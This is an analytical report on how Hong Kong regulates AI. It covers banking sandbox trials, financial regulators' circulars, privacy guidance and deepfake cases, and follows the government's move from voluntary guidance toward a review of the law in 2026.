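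The HKMA overstates the results when it concludes that the first cohort "conclusively demonstrated" the potential of generative AI to redefine banking. Banks proposed the use cases and supplied the results, while the HKMA, which both promotes and supervises AI adoption, helped to select the trials and wrote the report, so neither had much reason to dwell on failures. The trials can show that a technique works on a defined task and reveal practical problems early, but not how often a system would harm customers in daily use, particularly when the test data are artificial. Hang Seng Bank, for example, tested fraud investigation software on synthetic cases and found that over 90% of the extracted data matched the reference data, according to now財經's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*, but real case files are likely to be messier.

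### From chatbots to agents

The second cohort focused on "A.I. vs A.I.", which means using one AI system to check another or to detect AI-enabled fraud. 卢 (2026) reported in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* that by the end of the cohort's technical tests, over 60% of the use cases also involved agentic AI. HSBC tested a tool that turns text into sign language and another that looks for deepfake photographs and altered identity documents.

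Ping An Digital Bank reported over 96% accuracy in detecting deepfakes with technology from its own corporate group, according to a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026). Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how such a detector would perform at a bank, where most selfies are genuine. If 10,000 people submitted selfies, ten of them fake, a detector that was right 96% of the time for both real and fake selfies would catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 400 genuine customers. The bank would need staff to review those cases, or it would turn away many honest people.

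The first Sandbox++ cohort will test agents in customer onboarding, payments and insurance claims. Hang Seng plans to have an "AI judge" check a chatbot's replies before customers see them. A person will make the final decision in the bank's separate trial of checks on new business customers. These trials should provide more useful evidence about autonomy than the earlier sandbox's first cohort did, if the regulators publish error rates and failed trials as well as time savings.

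### Why driverless cars needed a law

Hong Kong regulates autonomous vehicles, which the 2025 guideline places in its high-risk tier, through a licensing system rather than guidance alone. Under the Road Traffic (Autonomous Vehicles) Regulation, which took effect on 1 March 2024, an operator needs a pilot licence from the Commissioner for Transport and a certificate for each vehicle to run trials on public roads. The Commissioner can set conditions on where the vehicles go and who supervises them, and can suspend or cancel the licence.

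The Transport Department issued the first licence in November 2024 to a subsidiary of the mainland technology company Baidu, for ten vehicles in North Lantau. The licence required a backup operator in the driver's seat, ready to take control.

Guidance alone would not have been enough for driverless cars, because existing traffic law assumed a human driver and guidance cannot override a statute. A bank, by contrast, can already use a chatbot without special permission. Driverless cars also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to take part in a trial. This danger does not fully explain the difference in regulation, however, since a wrongly refused loan can also seriously harm someone who had no say in how the bank tested its software.

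### When the author of the guidance is also the supervisor

In October 2024 the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau published its policy statement on AI in the financial market. The statement described a "dual-track" approach of promoting AI while managing risks such as cyberattacks and threats to data privacy. It called on financial institutions to adopt an AI governance strategy, judge risks case by case and keep humans involved. It relied on regulators to turn these aims into expectations that firms had reason to meet.

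The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued a circular on customer protection in the use of generative AI in August 2024. It covers four areas: governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy. A bank should tell customers when it uses generative AI and explain the limitations. As far as practicable, it should let them opt out and ask for human intervention. If it offers no opt-out, it should provide a way to request a review of the AI's decision. The HKMA also expects a person to stay involved in customer-facing uses during the early stages.

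A customer who is refused a bank loan therefore has a clearer way to reach a human than a job applicant does under the 2025 guideline. The words "as far as practicable" leave banks some discretion. The circular does not itself give customers a right to sue, so they depend on the bank's complaints process and the HKMA's willingness to act.

The Securities and Futures Commission's circular of November 2024, which covers licensed firms' use of language models in their business, is stricter about certain uses. Its four principles are responsibility of senior management, management of model risk, protection of data and systems, and control of outside suppliers. Firms can apply them in proportion to risk, but the commission treats investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk. For these uses, a person should check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and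 the firm should test whether small changes in a question alter the answer. A one-off warning that the client is dealing with AI is not enough.

Read literally, the circular rules out a chatbot that gives investment advice on its own, because nobody could check each reply in time. Ignoring the circular would not in itself be an offence, but the SFC could cite it as evidence that a broker was no longer fit to hold a licence.

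The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's (HKMA) 12 principles of 2019 already made banks' boards and senior managers accountable for decisions driven by AI (Asian Private Banker, *HKMA stresses senior management accountability for AI-driven decisions*). Raymond Chan King-wang, the HKMA's head of enforcement, told a conference in 2026 that it would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure of internal controls (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026).

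It is hard to tell how often the HKMA checks banks' use of AI. Its *Banking Stability* reports 138 on-site examinations in 2025, up from 119 in 2024. Only one was about model risk management, compared with none in 2024. Examiners may also have looked at AI during the 28 examinations on operational and technology risk or the 28 on money laundering, but the totals do not show whether they did.

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA announced "ART" (accountability, resilience and trust), a framework for banks. It is meant to give them a clear basis for developing and deploying AI, with defined responsibilities and effective human oversight, as they move from generative systems to agents. The HKMA has also issued a discussion paper on governing agentic AI in banking. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper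 but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult.

Agents make the customer's right to a review harder to put into practice. An agent that handles a loan application might collect documents, estimate income and reject the applicant. A reviewer who sees only the rejection could miss an error in the income estimate. *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, Contestability's response to the discussion paper, uses a hypothetical loan application to propose a practical test of whether customers can challenge such decisions. According to *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026), the HKMA is also exploring safeguards for transactions that agents make on their own, under a project called SAGE.

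### The Privacy Commissioner's guidance and checks

The Privacy Commissioner's guidance applies well beyond finance. In the 2021 guidance on ethical AI, the Commissioner asks organisations to be respectful, beneficial and fair to the people whose data they use. The guidance also sets out seven principles, including human oversight and transparency, and gives practical advice on governance, risk assessment, development and communication.

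The model framework of June 2024 is for organisations that buy AI from others, as most companies do. It recommends more human oversight for riskier uses. In high-risk uses, a person should remain in control of each decision ("human-in-the-loop"). In medium-risk uses, a person monitors the system and steps in when necessary. In low-risk uses, the system can decide on its own. The framework also recommends a plan for responding to AI incidents.

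The Commissioner cites assessing job applicants as an example of a use that may be high-risk, but ten months later the DPO put recruitment tools in its limited-risk tier. An employer should follow the Commissioner on this point, since only the Commissioner can investigate how the employer handles applicants' data.

The Commissioner has also checked what organisations do in practice:

| Result published | Organisations checked | Used AI | Of these, handled personal data through AI | Of these, assessed the privacy impact |
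|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2024** | 28 | 21 | 10 | 8 |
| **May 2025** | 60 | 48 | 24 | 20 |

The Commissioner found no breach of the Privacy Ordinance in either round. In both, every organisation that collected personal data through AI told people about the collection. In the second round, 23 of the 24 organisations that handled personal data had tested their systems before using them.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small and the Commissioner did not draw them at random. The share of organisations using AI rose from 75% to 80%, a change too small to establish a trend. Even in a random sample, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points for the first figure and 10 for the second. The finding of no breaches rests on only 34 cases across the two rounds. It also covers only data protection, so an organisation could give proper notice, complete a privacy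 assessment and still use software that ranks job applicants badly.

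## Why the government chose guidance, and why it is now reviewing the law

The government has defended its choice of guidance on three grounds: existing laws already cover most harms from AI, guidance can be changed faster than a statute, and strict rules would hold back innovation. Ministers have stated the first openly and often. They have mostly implied the other two, by promising to update documents "in a timely manner" and to balance development against risk. The main sources are ministers' replies to legislators, which the government publishes under labels such as LCQ18.

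### Is existing law enough?

In January 2024 the technology minister, Sun Dong, told the Legislative Council that most laws against crime in the real world also apply online, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ18*. Sun called the Privacy Ordinance "technology-neutral", meaning that its principles apply whatever tool an organisation uses. This is sensible in cases such as a data leak, where a lender that exposes customers' records breaks the same rule whether a clerk or a chatbot was at fault.

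Legislators challenged this view in July 2025. In *Developing a personal data protection regime framework*, Kong (2025) urged the government to improve data protection for "the age of AI". Li (2025) reported in *Hong Kong privacy law sufficient for AI era despite reform calls* that Erick Tsang, the minister responsible for privacy law, answered that the existing rules were robust enough. The council still passed an amended version of the motion, which did not bind the government.

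In the closing speech, quoted in PCPD's *Secretary for Constitutional and Mainland Affairs and Privacy Commissioner Attend Meeting* (2025), Tsang promised to review the data protection regime "in a timely manner". The government had said before January 2024 that it would study amending the ordinance, so for at least 18 months it had described the law as both adequate and in need of updating.

Tsang could point to the Privacy Commissioner's two rounds of compliance checks, which found no breach. But such checks test only whether organisations obey the existing law, not whether the law requires enough of them. For example, if software rejects a customer's loan application, she can request a copy of her data under the Privacy Ordinance, but she has no general right under it to have a person reconsider the decision.

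### The University of Hong Kong case

The clearest gap in existing law concerns sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. In July 2025 students at the University of Hong Kong alleged that a law student had used AI to make pornographic images of women from their photographs. They said a friend had found more than 700 images of 20 to 30 women on the student's laptop. The university gave the student a warning letter and told him to apologise. After a public outcry it reviewed the case again, and the Privacy Commissioner opened a criminal investigation.

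Since 2021 it has been a crime in Hong Kong to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image without the subject's consent. The offence covers images altered with AI, as Sun pointed out in January 2024. However, the women complained that the student had made and kept the images, and the offence covers neither act. The Privacy Ordinance may not help much either, since it exempts individuals from its main principles when they hold data only for recreational purposes.

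In March 2026, the acting technology minister, Lillian Cheong, said that existing ordinances regulate "the release of indecent photos" whether or not someone used AI to create them (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ6*). Her statement is correct but does not cover unreleased images.

Guidance cannot fill this gap, because only legislation can create a crime and someone who makes sexual deepfakes in secret is unlikely to follow official advice. A new offence would have a precedent in Hong Kong law, which already punishes people who make or possess child pornography, including computer-generated images. South Korea went further in 2024 and made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes of adults. There are still reasons to be cautious, because police would have to search private devices to prove the offence, and legislators would have to decide whether it covers crude drawings or only realistic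 images.

### The Arup case

Deepfake fraud gives the government a stronger argument. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers, totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), to accounts the fraudsters controlled.

This was already a serious crime under the Theft Ordinance, which punishes fraud with up to 14 years in prison, whatever tool the fraudster uses. The difficulty was preventing the fraud and finding those responsible. A labelling law like the mainland's would have made little difference, because people prepared to steal HK$200 million will not label their videos. Stricter checks on large payments, such as calling back on a known telephone number, would probably have helped more than an AI statute.

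When a fake video circulates in public, the platform showing it can remove it, even if the fraudsters are abroad. Unwire.hk, a Hong Kong technology site, described investment scams that used deepfakes of Elon Musk and the Chief Executive, John Lee. The government now wants a legal power to have potential financial scams taken down, which suggests that it no longer considers the fraud offence sufficient.

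It is hard to tell how common such crimes are. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, the police recorded 2,143 blackmail cases from January 2025 to May 2026 but do not count how many involved AI. Sun said this was because AI is only a tool for committing blackmail, not a separate category of crime. This makes sense in law, but it leaves the government without the figures it would need to show that existing law is adequate.

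There is a similar lack of evidence on chatbots. In March 2026 the legislator Sunny Tan asked whether the government had assessed how well its two main AI documents prevent chatbots from inducing users to commit suicide or break the law. Sun's reply, in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, described what the documents recommend but reported no assessment. Sun added that overseas companies "may refer to" the documents and must obey Hong Kong law if they extend their business to the city.

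### Does guidance keep pace with technology?

Guidance should be quicker to change than a statute, because the DPO can revise it without a vote in the legislature. In practice, the speed of revision has varied. The DPO's predecessor revised the 2021 framework in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. But between August 2023 and the rewrite of December 2025, the framework went 28 months without a substantive change while generative AI spread through offices and schools.

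The 2025 guideline was not especially quick to produce either. The government had commissioned the research for it by January 2024 and published the guideline in April 2025. By then the mainland's binding Interim Measures had been in force for 20 months, which shows that binding rules can also be made quickly. However, mainland agencies can issue such rules without a vote in a legislature, so the comparison does not show how fast Hong Kong could pass a law.

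The government's response to AI agents shows that it can issue basic advice quickly but needs longer to produce a full guideline. After an agent nicknamed "lobster" became popular on the mainland in early 2026, the DPO advised departments not to install such software on computers connected to the government's internal network. It also told users to isolate agents from other systems and manage passwords carefully. Sun had told legislators about this advice by 22 April (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ19*). But the government does not plan to publish a full safety guideline for agents until 2027, although Singapore already has one.

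Hong Kong could put a few lasting duties in an ordinance, such as a duty to report serious incidents, and leave the technical detail to codes that a regulator can revise. A law that listed technical tests for today's chatbots could soon be out of date, and late technical standards have already delayed the EU's high-risk rules. But ministers praise the Privacy Ordinance, which dates from the 1990s, because its broad principles still apply to new technology.

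### Would strict rules drive business away?

Ministers usually present this as a balance. The government wants to encourage innovation while protecting safety and to make Hong Kong's AI industry more competitive, according to TVB's *施政報告2026｜加大推動各行各業應用AI 研立法規管深偽技術相關詐騙罪案* (2026). The concern about competitiveness is reasonable, since compliance costs burden small firms most and an AI company can easily choose Singapore instead. But in their replies, ministers don't estimate what a law would cost or give an example of a company it would deter.

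The mainland shows that binding rules and a strong AI industry can coexist. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have built some of the world's best open models under binding rules on generative AI. But they also have a huge home market, which Hong Kong lacks, so their success does not prove that the same rules would be harmless there.

If more AI companies come to Hong Kong, it will be difficult to tell whether the light rules or government spending attracted them. In March 2025 the government listed a HK$3 billion scheme to subsidise computing, HK$1 billion for a new AI research institute and a planned HK$10 billion fund for AI, robotics and other industries (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ20*).

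The government also wants Hong Kong to serve both mainland and international business. Sun said in March 2025 that the city was "poised to converge both Mainland and international data" under "One Country, Two Systems". In August 2025 Beijing issued detailed policy on "AI Plus", its programme for bringing AI into every part of the economy. The Hong Kong Government followed with measures to widen the use of AI in industry, announced in the 2025 Policy Address, the Chief Executive's annual statement of plans.

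The government may have chosen guidance partly to avoid having to pick between mainland and foreign rules, though ministers do not say so in these replies. The DPO can cite mainland labelling rules and European risk tiers in the same document without requiring companies to follow either. A binding law would need to be more definite, for example on whether a chatbot's provider is responsible for political content.

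But guidance does not remove the legal differences that businesses face. The Deputy Secretary for Justice, Cheung Kwok-kwan, told legislators in May 2026 that Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao have different rules on where organisations may store data and how they may send it across the boundary (Hong Kong Government's *LCQ4*). Since December 2023, a standard contract has simplified transfers of personal information from the mainland to Hong Kong. This has probably helped companies with offices on both sides more than another set of ethical principles would have.

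### A law to help AI developers

The government concluded that existing copyright law was not enough. Developers copy huge numbers of books, articles and pictures to train models. Sun told legislators in January 2024 that copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and can lead to civil or criminal liability. Guidelines cannot authorise copying that the Copyright Ordinance forbids.

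In July 2024, the government proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The exception would cover both commercial and non-commercial use. The safeguards under discussion included requiring developers to have lawful access to a work and allowing copyright owners to opt out. Technology companies wanted the legal certainty, while copyright owners feared losing income from licences.

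This proposal weakens the claim that legislation holds back innovation, since legislation can also permit new activities, as Hong Kong's regulation on driverless cars does. In both cases the government turned to legislation when existing law hindered developers, but it was slower to do so when the law left a gap for people harmed by AI.

### From defending the law to reviewing it

The government changed course in September 2025, two months after Tsang defended the privacy rules. In his Policy Address that month, Lee proposed a working group of several departments to review the law. A commentary in China Daily (2025) welcomed the idea but called for companies to adopt principles based on the DPO's framework in the meantime, because AI was developing quickly.

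The Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, chaired the first meeting of the group's steering committee on 6 March 2026. Each bureau was to look for gaps in the laws it was responsible for and propose solutions, while the Department of Justice coordinated the work (*SJ convenes meeting on AI* (2026)). This arrangement makes good use of each bureau's expertise, but it asks bureaux to find fault with their own laws. Problems that cross several areas, such as who pays when an AI product injures someone, could easily be missed unless the Department of Justice takes them up.

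The group's full name is the Inter-Departmental Working Group to Review Legislation to Support Wider Application of AI, so it has to promote AI as well as control its risks. According to CGTN (2026), the new AI research institute will also have both roles, helping companies develop AI and advising on how to regulate it.

Ministers became more open to legislation as the year went on. In March, Cheong said the government had not yet decided whether any individual issue needed a law. In April, the Digital Policy Office (2026) described the review as a response to AI-generated fraud and misinformation. By June, Lam said that harmful uses such as deepfake fraud might need legislation, while guidance or public education could deal with some other areas (香港中通社, *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能*, 2026).

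In July the legislator Michelle Tang asked about compulsory labels for AI content and about a law against faking someone's voice or face without consent. Sun answered both questions together, saying that the guideline already recommended labels and that the working group would consider whether new laws were necessary and feasible. In August the Hong Kong Government reported that legislators wanted it to study a dedicated law on AI-generated content and stronger regulation of online platforms.

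### The seven measures of September 2026

Lee's 2026 Policy Address, on 16 September, set out seven areas of work on AI risk:

1. **Crime.** Study new laws against deepfake crimes and create a power to remove potential financial scams from the internet.
2. **Children.** Review the risks that social media and AI pose to minors.
3. **Ethics.** Work with industry bodies on a framework for AI ethics and governance.
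4. **Safe use.** Promote safe use of AI in different industries, including guidance for airports in 2027.
5. **Liability.** Clarify who is responsible when an AI product causes an accident or other damage.
6. **Agents.** Publish a safety guideline for AI agents in 2027.
7. **Wider effects.** Study how AI affects employment and what training workers need.

The Chief Secretary, the city's second most senior official, coordinates this work, and a new AI commissioner in the DPO will help bureaux carry it out (*普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026)). As described, the commissioner will be a coordinator, not a regulator with power to investigate companies.

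The first, second and fifth areas are the most likely to produce new laws, and Lam said that the Department of Justice had a relatively important role in all three (*人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026)). The other areas mostly involve guidance, training or research. The government therefore still prefers guidance for ordinary uses of AI, but is considering legislation where someone could suffer serious harm.

Companies that sell AI products to the government will have to follow the DPO's guidelines and declare that their products meet safety and ethical requirements. If the government writes these terms into its contracts, it could take action against a supplier that makes a false declaration. The guidelines would then bind these suppliers without a new statute, but only for products that the government buys.

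### What is law and what is still under study

The first review of more than 600 laws, which Lam mentioned on 2 December 2026, was complete by 5 November, when 星島日報's *法律周2026探討AI挑戰 林定國強調法律界須堅守以人為本與誠信原則* (2026) reported it. The chapter numbers of Hong Kong's main ordinances only run into the 600s, so departments appear to have looked at most of the statute book. The government has not said how many of those laws need to change.

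| Issue | Law already in force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexual deepfakes of adults** | Offence of publishing or threatening to publish intimate images | Under study by the Law Reform Commission, with a public consultation to follow |
| **Deepfake fraud** | Fraud offence | Law Reform Commission studying possible changes |
| **Online financial scams** | Fraud offence | Government proposes a takedown power and promised a consultation in 2026 |
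| **Labels on AI content** | No general duty to label | Voluntary under the 2025 guideline; possible legislation under study |
| **Children's use of social media and AI** | General criminal and privacy law | Dedicated group to study laws and other measures |
| **Accidents caused by AI products** | Negligence and contract law | Working group studying whether these are sufficient |
| **AI agents** | General law | Safety guideline planned for 2027; code or regulations under study |
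| **Text and data mining** | Copying needs permission unless an exception applies | Exception proposed in 2024; no bill by March 2026 |

The Law Reform Commission, which advises the government on changes to the law, could take the longest. Its cybercrime subcommittee began work in 2019, and the commission published the project's first report, on crimes against computers such as hacking, in January 2026. Deepfakes belong to the second part of the project, on older crimes that people commit using computers. 星島日報 reported in September that the commission would break with its usual practice and announce results early.

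Even so, the next administration may have to decide whether making a sexual deepfake becomes a crime. Lee's current term ends on 30 June 2027, and any bill would first have to go through drafting and probably a consultation.
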